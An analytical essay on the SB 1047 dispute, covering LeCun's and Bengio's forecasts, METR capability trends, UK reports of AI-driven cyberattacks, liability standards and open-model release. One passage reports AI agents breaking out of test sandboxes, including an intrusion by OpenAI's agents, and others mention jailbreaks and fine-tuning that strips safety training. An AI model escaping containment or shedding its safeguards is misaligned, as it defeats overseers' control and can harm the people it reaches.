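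LeCun's confidence about future systems came from a different design, which he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and later called "objective-driven AI". Such a system would use a world model to predict the results of possible actions and a cost function to score those results, then choose the actions with the lowest cost. Engineers would add guardrails as further costs or limits. A household robot holding a knife could have a rule against swinging its arm near people. The system would have to satisfy these rules every time it made a plan. Developers of language models, by contrast, mostly train safe behaviour into them by example, and users keep finding prompts that get around it.

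Building the rules in would be an advantage if it worked, but it would depend on the world model predicting consequences correctly and on engineers describing everything the system should avoid. A robot that fails to predict that a child will run into the kitchen can break the knife rule while following its plan exactly.

### Weak systems now and safe systems later

LeCun often combined two claims, that current AI cannot cause a catastrophe and that future AI will be safe. Both could be true, but they support different policies. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he again made both, saying that AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that, with proper safety standards, developing it would be safer than building jet aircraft, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report by the Korean outlet iNews24 (박, 2026).

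If current systems are too weak to be dangerous, a legislature should leave them alone and watch what comes next. SB 1047 largely did that, because its thresholds were above every model that existed when the legislature voted. The weakness of the 2024 models was therefore a poor objection to the bill. LeCun needed to show that the next, larger generation would be harmless too, so his case relied heavily on his forecast of slow progress.

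A safe design for future systems might make the law unnecessary, but only if the companies building the most powerful systems adopt it. In 2024 those companies were building larger language models, the kind of system LeCun considered a dead end. His alternative offers no protection if one of those models is more capable than he expected.

The jet comparison also supports Bengio's case. The August letter cited aircraft as a technology that industry and governments had made safe together, and attributed Boeing's failures to regulators who had let the company regulate itself. LeCun's version depends on someone setting proper standards, but it does not settle whether that should be the companies or the state, which the two sides were arguing about in California.

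In Seoul, LeCun added that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over. This is a reasonable argument against a sudden takeover, but Aaronson had used gradual progress as an argument for the bill. He thought a law like SB 1047 would do little against a superintelligence that arrived overnight and would make the most difference if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond.

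### The letter's forecast after a year

Bengio and his co-authors wrote that removing the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake. Their one prediction with a date was that this would become "even more evident within a year" (by August 2025), once developers had released a more capable generation of systems.

The best evidence for the forecast came from the companies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In July OpenAI applied its own safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. Neither company had proved its model dangerous. OpenAI called its decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully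 help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions concern the first harm on SB 1047's list, and OpenAI had opposed the bill. They show that within a year two leading developers considered the danger plausible enough to spend money on. They also weaken the case for the bill a little, because both companies acted without it. Whether the veto was a mistake depends on what less careful developers would do, which can't be inferred from two voluntary decisions.

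General progress over the year was steady but not explosive. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures it by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in August 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. He had thought there were reasonable arguments for much faster progress, perhaps to eight-hour tasks by that point, but this had not happened. He saw no very large jumps despite some very large training runs.

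The letter correctly predicted that more capable systems would arrive within a year, and the companies' own precautions made the biological risk harder to dismiss. But nothing had happened by August 2025 that would force a sceptic to agree that the veto was a mistake. LeCun could fairly have cited Greenblatt's figures as evidence that the next steps were hard.

### Progress in 2026

That became more difficult the following year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model's was about five hours. By March the estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours, and that month Cotra (2026) called her forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because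 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

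These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If a fixed share of steps went wrong beyond repair, models could not have gone from tasks of about one hour, METR's estimate for the best model in March 2025, to tasks of about 12 hours a year later. Either the share of bad steps fell by a factor of about 12, or models learned to recover from their mistakes. In both cases, developers could overcome the obstacle he described without abandoning language models.

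There is also some evidence on his charge that people in the laboratories overrated their ability to make fast progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reported the central estimate from METR's November study of Anthropic, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

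The estimate is uncertain, but it counts against LeCun because it came from outside evaluators rather than the enthusiastic employees he criticised. It doesn't show that every employee who signed the 2024 letter was right about the pace, and it has no bearing on whether they overrated their company's lead over its rivals.

### Cyberattacks

Among the harms SB 1047 listed, the public evidence has changed most for cyberattacks on infrastructure. On 3 November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials pointed to the surge in software flaws that vendors were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

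Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The tools were fast, exhaustive and cheap to run on a large scale. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later activity.

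Parts of the same warning support LeCun's scepticism. The NCSC said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

SB 1047's definition didn't require an attack to be new, though. It counted the damage from a series of attacks together, so a tool that made familiar attacks faster and cheaper could in principle have reached $500 million in damage through volume. The exclusion for public information probably wouldn't have applied, since it concerned information that a model supplied, and an agent that breaks into a network does more than supply information.

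The agency expects worse, and warned in NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. On 1 December it published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explained that two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaw. A simulation has no defenders trying to save a real company, so success there is weaker evidence than a real intrusion. But finding a way in without a planted flaw is close to what attacking real infrastructure would require.

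This is roughly what Bengio and his co-authors meant by risks that "could emerge within years". Tests now show the ability to attack, and criminals are using weaker versions of it. A critical harm would also require an attack on important infrastructure that killed many people or caused damage on the scale the bill set.

### The case that remains for LeCun

None of the incidents in the NCSC's November warnings came with a death toll or damage figure near that level. If no critical harm has occurred anywhere since 2024, LeCun can say that the sceptics have been right about outcomes so far, but the absence of harm over that period is weak evidence about its probability. Even if the yearly chance of a critical harm were as high as 5%, there would be about a 90% chance of two years without one. Bengio could therefore be right that the precautions were worth taking even if no critical harm occurs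 in a particular year.

A better argument for LeCun's position is that the models' abilities remain uneven. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. This is harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

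This is more reassuring for some harms than for others. Uneven performance is a serious handicap for an agent that has to run a factory or manage a long project without supervision. It matters less to an attacker, who can try again. An attack that works one time in ten has a more than 99% chance of working at least once in fifty independent attempts, as long as nobody stops the attacker first.

LeCun has accepted part of the evidence. He said in Seoul, according to 박, that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is large for this dispute because AI research and cyberattacks both take place in software, so he has conceded the most in the area covered by SB 1047's cyberattack category.

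His view of the danger has not changed. He told the Seoul audience that an AI takeover was science fiction and that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In an interview published on 1 October, Forlini had asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, including an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, inside "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He may well be right about the cause, but bad engineering at a leading laboratory is a reason to require precautions. SB 1047 would have applied to harm from a badly contained agent whether or not the agent had aims of its own.

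Bengio has become more worried. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) described him, in an interview on 24 November, as concerned that society is not ready for what is coming.

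## Who should answer for harm done with a model

If a criminal used an AI model to cut power to part of California, the criminal would be the obvious person to punish. In some cases, SB 1047 would also have made the model's developer liable. Much of the industry's opposition concerned how often that would happen and whether a careful developer could still be sued.

American law has two main standards for deciding who pays for harm. Under negligence, a party that causes harm pays only if it was careless. The victim has to show that the party owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the loss. The duty is usually to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible party would have taken with the knowledge available at the time. Under strict liability, a party pays even if it took every sensible precaution. If a demolition company's explosives throw debris through a neighbour's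 roof, the company must pay for the damage however carefully its crew worked.

AI developers in California could already be liable for negligence. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that SB 1047 therefore mostly clarified what reasonable care meant for frontier models. Makers of defective products had faced strict liability in California since 1963. But courts had developed that rule for physical goods, and in 2024 it was unclear whether an AI model counted as a product.

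### What the Attorney General could have asked for

Section 22606 of the enrolled bill put California's Attorney General in charge of enforcement, with the power to sue over any violation, though the conditions differed by remedy. Victims could not sue under the bill, but an employee whose company punished them for whistleblowing could ask a court for an order.

| Remedy | Condition | Amount or effect |
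| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil penalty | From 2026, a violation that causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety | Up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones |
| Damages | A violation | No fixed limit; punitive damages under the state's general rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud |
| Injunction | A violation; California courts normally also want a threat of irreparable injury | An order to do something or stop doing it |

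SB 1047 capped civil penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. A company that spent $150 million on computing would have faced at most $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The June version, according to the privacy committee's analysis, had applied the percentages to all development costs except labour. If data and other expenses had added $50 million, the same company's maximum penalties under that version would have been $20 million and $60 million.

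These penalties were small compared with the disasters the bill addressed. A $15 million penalty is 3% of $500 million, the smallest loss that could count as a critical harm based on cost alone, and the money would have gone to a state enforcement fund rather than to victims. (SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, caps fines at $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.) Companies risked more from damages, which could be as large as the loss itself. The June version of the bill allowed damages for "persons aggrieved", but the enrolled text dropped that phrase, so a court would have had to decide whose losses the state could recover.

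The bill's supporters sometimes made the conditions for a lawsuit sound stricter than they were. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which Bengio signed, also listed mass casualties or $500 million of damage among the conditions for financial responsibility. Section 22606 did not require harm on that scale. If the company in the example had neglected its security, and thieves had stolen the model and used it to take $2 million from bank accounts, the loss would have been far too small to count as a critical harm. But because the violation led to a theft, the state could still have asked for a penalty of up to $15 million.

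For most of the bill's duties, the central issue in court would have been whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill gave four factors for a judge or jury to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
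- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

None of these was conclusive. For example, two developers' models might each help an attacker shut down a power station. One developer hired outside hackers to test its model, fixed what they found and kept records, but missed a technique nobody had seen before. The other had an equally good written plan but skipped half the tests to meet a launch date. The first developer would have had a strong defence and the second a very weak one, even though the damage was the same.

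The bill also closed two ways of avoiding payment. A developer could not use its terms of service to pass its liability on to customers. A court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would have stopped the state from collecting.

### From assurance to care

Until August, the bill required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the draft, this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Lovely quoted that line against investors who claimed that developers would have to certify their models as harmless. Mozilla, writing with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, objected that the definition was open-ended. The objection was fair, because the draft ruled out certainty as the standard but left courts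 to work out how much assurance was reasonable.

Reasonable care, by contrast, is the most common standard in tort law, as Calvin pointed out, so a judge could have drawn on a long history of cases about doctors, drivers and manufacturers. Suppose a company runs every test known to its field, but the tests are too crude to show whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the June version, the state could have argued that nobody had reasonable assurance, however hard the company had tried. Under the final version, the state would have had to show that a sensible developer would have acted differently.

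Running every available test might not always have been a defence, because a sensible developer may decide to wait if the danger is grave and the tests are weak.

The amended bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, without mentioning care. Under a literal reading, a company that had tested its model carefully and honestly misjudged the danger could have broken this ban. A court would probably have asked whether the risk looked unreasonable at the time of release, which is close to asking whether the company was negligent, but a cautious company lawyer would still have noticed the omission.

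### Perjury

The other well-known August change removed the penalty of perjury that earlier drafts had imposed on the company officer who signed the yearly document on a model's dangers. Y Combinator had warned that developers might "go to jail" merely for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models.

That claim was wrong about every draft. As Wiener replied, perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a mistaken forecast about a model is not perjury. In its August response, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quibbled with his wording of the legal test but accepted that he was "generally correct".

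Its better argument was that officers' lawyers would have told them to list every possible danger, so the state would have learned very little. The officers would have had to swear to estimates as vague as the "magnitude" of a possible catastrophe and decide which of many remote dangers to mention. Andrew Ng made a related point in *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*. He wrote that leading researchers were unsure what harms a model might cause, so he did not see how a team of developers could work this out and declare it under penalty of perjury.

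The August amendments turned the certification into a "statement of compliance" and removed the perjury penalty. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that only civil penalties for false statements remained. Calvin wrote more cautiously that the bill created no new criminal liability and that existing law on false documents still applied. Legally, the change helped only officers who knowingly lied, since honest ones had never risked conviction. It may have done more to reassure honest officers, who would no longer have had to swear to a guess. It did little to prevent the padding that Andreessen Horowitz predicted, because the final bill still required the same estimates.

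### The motor in the blender

Most of these changes dealt with how the bill treated developers, but the opponents' deeper objection was that it should not have been aimed at developers at all. In his posts on SB 1047, LeCun mostly predicted consequences, such as the death of start-ups, without explaining how liability would produce them. In a July post that Fortune reproduced, however, he praised an "excellent argument" by Ng against what he called an "ignominious" regulation. Ng's letters are the clearest account of the reasoning behind LeCun's position.

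In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng distinguishes a technology, which people can use in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and Ng thinks the same is true of an AI product and the model inside it. Mozilla and its co-signers compared a model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note.

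He then argues that a developer cannot prevent misuse. Users find jailbreaks even for models that companies keep on their own servers, and fine-tuning can strip the safety training from an open model. According to Korte and Gardiner, Meta's June letter likewise argued that SB 1047 would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations* quoted the letter's objection to "disproportionate obligations on model developers".

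Opponents of the bill also argued that developers would stop building models, or build much weaker ones, if they were liable for misuse they couldn't prevent. Ng compared this to holding motor makers liable for every harmful use of a motor. In his view, they would close or make motors too small to be useful, and the world would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs. Meta predicted that companies would stop releasing models openly and that the market would shrink to a handful of companies.

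Ng concluded that the law should govern applications. A regulator could set safety rules for medical AI, for example, as it does for blenders, and ban some uses. The AI Alliance recommended the same approach in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, and Newsom's veto message later faulted the bill for ignoring where a model is deployed.

#### Where the comparison fails

Ng is right that a model is a general tool and that no one can prevent all misuse of it. But the comparison with a motor is flawed because a frontier model might supply expertise, the hardest part of a weapon to get. Motors of a given size all do roughly the same job, so a bomb maker who can't get one brand will buy another.

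The bill made almost the same distinction with its phrase "materially enabled" and its exclusion for public information. According to the academics' letter, this meant a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could have done the same damage with a search engine or a weak model. Under such a rule, neither the maker of an ordinary motor used in a guided bomb nor the developer of the word processor would be liable.

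Carlos Gaitan, who runs the weather-forecasting company Benchmark Labs, told reporters he worried that as his models grew, he would be liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts to start a fire. The same rule deals with this fear. The bill would have applied only if his company spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, and even then an arsonist could get a forecast from any newspaper.

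The history of cars is also evidence against the claim that liability for misuse stops development. Most crashes are a driver's fault, but courts still expect manufacturers to design for them because crashes are a foreseeable result of selling cars. A manufacturer can owe damages if a badly designed seat or fuel tank makes the injuries worse. Despite this liability, carmakers have kept selling cars that are fast enough to hurt people.

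Both sides in California compared AI developers to carmakers. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, said that developers should answer for harm as a car company does when its seat belts fail. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, thought the bill was more like blaming manufacturers for every accident involving a car that its driver had modified (Government Technology reported both remarks). Banafa's case is too easy, since a broken seat belt is a defect in the manufacturer's own product. Midha's comparison would fit a law that made developers liable for every accident, but under SB 1047 it mattered whether the developer had been careless. It is harder to decide how far a developer should answer for changes that other people make to an open model.

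Some cases support the opponents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, victims sued the company that made the bomb's ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because it considered the bombers' crime unforeseeable and the real cause of the deaths. The bombing is closer to SB 1047's weapons category than a car crash is, and the ruling suggests that it would be difficult to sue a developer under ordinary tort law after a terrorist attack.

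AI developers would find it harder to argue that they did not foresee a misuse. The large ones promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to assess severe risks from their models. A company that has tested whether its model can help with biological weapons can hardly tell a court that it never considered such misuse.

Regulating applications is also less workable against criminals. It works when the user is an identifiable organisation that the state can inspect, such as a hospital that reads scans with a model. The academics asked what the "application" is when a malicious person uses a model to do massive damage. Andreessen Horowitz replied, in effect, that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. But the prospect of prison may not deter a terrorist, and few criminals could pay for the damage if they caused a $500 million blackout.

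The academics thought the cost of such harm should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent it, which will not always be the developer. A power company that leaves its control systems open to the internet may be able to prevent an attack more cheaply than the company whose model helped plan it. Nothing in SB 1047 stopped a court from also holding the power company responsible under other laws. The academics accepted that people who deploy AI in dangerous settings should answer for the risks they create, but they objected to leaving the developer out entirely.

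### Medicines, aircraft and food

Bengio used different comparisons to answer the charge that the bill punished developers. He wrote that society does not let companies judge their own work in pharmaceuticals, aerospace or food safety, and that rules for cars, electrical appliances and buildings are an ordinary part of life. In a joint letter, he, Hinton, Lessig and Russell complained that AI systems capable of causing catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers.

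These examples show that safety rules for manufacturers are normal, but they don't refute Ng. He could reply that a medicine is an application, because a regulator approves it for particular illnesses after trials that measure a particular benefit. There is no equivalent trial for a model that writes poems, software and laboratory instructions. Electrical appliances are a poor example for Bengio, because Ng wanted the state to regulate products such as blenders.

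The comparison is more useful for showing how mild the bill was. A drug company needs the government's permission before it sells a new medicine, while SB 1047 let developers release models on their own judgement. Bengio and colleagues made this point in their joint letter, adding that the bill "doesn't even hold companies strictly liable in the event that a catastrophe does occur". That is true of the final text, though its ban on release leaves some room for argument.

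### Whether the bill added liability

Wiener often answered the industry by saying that developers already faced the risk of more lawsuits than his bill would create. He wrote in July that existing law lets anyone harmed by a model sue, whatever the size of the model or the loss. Only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047, and only over the largest models. Wiener had considered letting members of the public sue under the bill, but rejected the idea.

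Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that existing liability is limited because contracts govern most use of software, and California courts bar negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract covers them. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision. This argument is weak for catastrophes, since someone in a hospital that loses power in an attack has no contract with the developer whose model the attacker used.

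However, California's limits on financial claims go beyond contracts. In 2019 the same court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles could not sue the gas company for negligence over lost income alone. If thousands of shops lost income in a cyberattack that damaged no property, they might have had no claim against a careless developer under ordinary tort law. SB 1047 would have let the state ask for damages, so it might well have added liability here.

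SB 1047 could also have helped private victims indirectly. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. The bill left all other legal remedies in place, so a victim could probably have cited a violation in an ordinary lawsuit.

Wiener was therefore right that existing law allowed more people to sue over more models. Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the bill created new duties, with penalties that a developer might owe on top of any compensation. In its letter, the firm called these remedies "extraordinary", and in August they included court orders to shut down or delete a model. The final text no longer named those orders, but it let a court grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate, so a judge might still have considered one in an extreme case.

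According to Lovely, Anthropic had proposed going much further, by dropping most enforcement that came before any harm and holding a developer liable only if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted part of this. After August, the bill no longer imposed civil penalties for violations that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat, but it still required companies to file statements and pay for audits, and it still let the state ask for an injunction.

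### Complaints that outlived their target

Several opponents kept attacking provisions that the bill no longer contained, or had never contained. In September, after Newsom had received the final text, *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), from the technology industry association CCIA, warned of liability for "failing to guarantee against harmful uses of their models by third parties", although no version of the bill had required a guarantee.

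NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups acknowledged the amendments in their letter to Newsom, then wrote that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models won't create harm. The sentence only makes sense with the old word, "assurance", because "care" describes how a company behaves and doesn't guarantee a result.

In a congressional letter sent on 7 August, Zoe Lofgren claimed that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for "a party misusing their technology downstream" (House Science Committee). When other members of Congress repeated this claim, Lessig (2024) answered "Wrong" in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. He explained that a developer would be liable for someone else's misuse only if it had failed in the ordinary duty of care that everyone else already has. Lessig was right about the enrolled text, but he made the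 duty sound more familiar than it was, since most companies don't have to write a plan against mass casualties, publish it and pay for a yearly audit of it.

NetChoice and its co-signers had a stronger complaint, that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". This was true of every version of the bill, since its duties began before training and applied even if nobody ever misused the model. Someone who thinks the state should stay out of development therefore had as much reason to oppose the final bill as the first draft. The amendments also didn't resolve Meta's broader claim that developers bore too much of the burden, although its warning about scenarios developers could not prevent became much weaker once the bill judged them by reasonable care.

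### Weil's case for strict liability

In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) supported the bill's safety rules but thought it was too lenient on developers. He argued that developers of frontier models should pay for the harm their models cause even when they have broken no rule. He was writing in May about a draft with the looser "limited duty exemption", but his main criticism applies equally to the final text.

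His reason was that nobody knows how to make these systems safe. After a catastrophe, the state has to prove that the developer should have done something else, which is very difficult when no one had yet thought of anything better. A company can therefore protect itself by matching its competitors, and has little reason to look for safety methods that none of them use.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a $20 million research programme would halve that chance. The programme would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, more than it costs, so society should want it. But if no other developer has such a programme, a court is unlikely to call a company careless for not having one. Under negligence, the company can save the $20 million and probably owe nothing if the disaster happens. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $100 million without the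 programme and $70 million with it, so the company would fund the research.

This assumes that the company could pay $10 billion. If it has only $2 billion, a disaster would bankrupt it and others would bear the rest of the loss. Its expected cost is $20 million without the research programme and $30 million with it, so strict liability no longer gives it a reason to do the research.

Weil proposed two remedies for this problem. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, so that an insurer would examine the risk before release. Courts would also award large punitive damages when a model did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have done much worse. A developer would then pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had money. SB 1047 did not require insurance. Its final text tied punitive damages to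 California's ordinary rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud, so a careful developer whose model nearly caused a disaster would not have owed them.

Weil also questioned why the civil penalties depended on training costs. Under the bill, a company that spent $1.5 billion on computing could owe ten times as much as one that spent $150 million, even if the cheaper model was more dangerous. He acknowledged that training costs are easy to calculate, but he wanted penalties based on risk.

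Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting, so extending it to AI would not have needed a wholly new legal principle. In the summary of American tort law that Weil quotes, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations was uncommon in 2024, but a developer would probably have argued that its activity was running a chatbot, which millions of people used every day. Weil expected some courts to be reluctant to treat software this way.

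Weil argued that strict liability would not stop innovation because it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. But developers don't collect most of the value their models create, and a company that gives its model away collects very little of it. Such a company could do far more good than harm and still lose money if it had to pay for all the harm. LeCun's warning about open source would therefore have been much stronger against Weil's proposal than it was against SB 1047.

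## What open release would have meant under the bill

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off or stop people from changing it. SB 1047 would have excused developers from shutting down copies they did not control, but it would have required them to assess, before release, what other people might turn the model into. Whether the bill would have killed open-source AI, as LeCun predicted, depends mostly on how burdensome that assessment would have been.

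### Shutting down copies

Under the bill's enrolled text, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and its derivatives (copies and certain modified versions) wherever the developer controlled them.

Suppose a company runs a covered model in its own chatbot and also publishes the weights, which 10,000 people download. In a full shutdown, the company would have to turn off the chatbot, but the downloaded copies would keep running and the company would not have broken any rule.

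Earlier drafts were less clear about how the shutdown requirement applied to open models. In May 2024 the AI Alliance pointed out that developers lose control of an open model once someone downloads it, and asked how a shutdown would work. The draft had an exception for freely licensed copies, but the California Chamber of Commerce called it "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". In June the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote the definition of a shutdown so that a developer could build the capability into the hardware running a model instead of the model itself.

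The rewrite created a new ambiguity because it limited the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but put no such limit on the shutdown of "a covered model". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a downloaded copy seemed to be exempt under one line and included under the other. Fei-Fei Li wrote that the "kill switch" would destroy open source, and Brookings hesitated to call this a misrepresentation because of the ambiguity. The final amendments added the control limit to covered models.

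One provision could still have affected a downloaded copy. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, including machines that were only running one. A cloud provider could therefore have cut off a business using a downloaded model on that scale, but the provision did not apply to copies that people ran on their own computers.

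Bengio welcomed the shutdown requirement's exception for copies outside the developer's control, which he said was designed to let open-source developers comply. The commentator Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that the exception treated open models more leniently than closed ones. He also considered this dangerous, because nobody could shut down a model in an emergency if its weights were public. By August 2024, the shutdown requirement was a poor argument against the bill. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 dropped the requirement altogether, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

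### Responsibility for a modified model

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the fine-tuner had no duties and the original developer remained responsible for the model.

Calvin explained that a person or company had to reach the limits alone to count as a developer. If one company spent $6 million fine-tuning an open model and a second spent another $6 million on the result, neither would qualify. He expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting a project to avoid the rule. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described the $10 million floor as a response to fears that the bill would chill open-source development.

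The legislature changed this rule several times. Under the 16 May version, according to Brookings, a company could have altered someone else's model indefinitely without ever taking over the liability. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reported that Wiener promised a fix and told a meeting that developers would not be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model. The next draft set the limit at 25% of the computing power used to train the original. In June the privacy committee replaced the percentage with the fixed number of operations.

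For a model at the bill's minimum size, the two limits are close, because 25% of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, but they diverge for larger models. If the original model took 10^27 operations to train, then under the percentage rule responsibility would have passed to a fine-tuner only after 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than eight times the fixed limit. The fixed limit therefore favoured developers of the largest open models, since responsibility would have passed to a heavy fine-tuner sooner.

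Most fine-tuning falls far below either limit, so the original developer's duties before release mattered more. The developer's testing procedure had to cover "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, connecting a model to tools or data, and removing its safeguards. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent the original model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm, and could not release the model if either posed an unreasonable risk of doing so.

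These duties would have applied to every covered model but been harder to meet for an open one. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, either of which could help someone make a biological weapon. The first company keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can block dangerous requests, suspend accounts and fix jailbreaks as it learns of them. The second publishes the weights and can do none of this. In practice, the second company would have had to show that its model was acceptably safe with the safeguards removed.

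### A mistake in the definition of a derivative

The enrolled text listed four kinds of derivative: an unmodified copy, a copy modified in some way other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and a fine-tuned copy. A fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and, read literally, cost *more* than $10 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $200,000 did not count.

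The table applies the bill's literal wording to four fine-tuning runs. The calculations for the first three use an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1. The calculation for the last uses an assumed price of 32 cents per chip-hour.

| Cost | Operations | Does the fine-tuner become a developer? | Is the result a fine-tuned derivative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
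| $200,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| $20 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| $60 million | 3.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No, it is a new covered model |
| $9 million | 3.5 × 10^25 | No | No |

At $2 per chip-hour, a fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used more than about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the computing power Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

This was almost certainly a drafting mistake. The privacy committee's June text defined a fine-tuned derivative by the compute limit alone. The $10 million floor came later. It makes sense in the definition of a covered model, where it spares small fine-tuners from becoming developers. But the drafters seem to have put the same words into the definition of a derivative, where the floor excludes the cheap modifications that the definition was meant to include.

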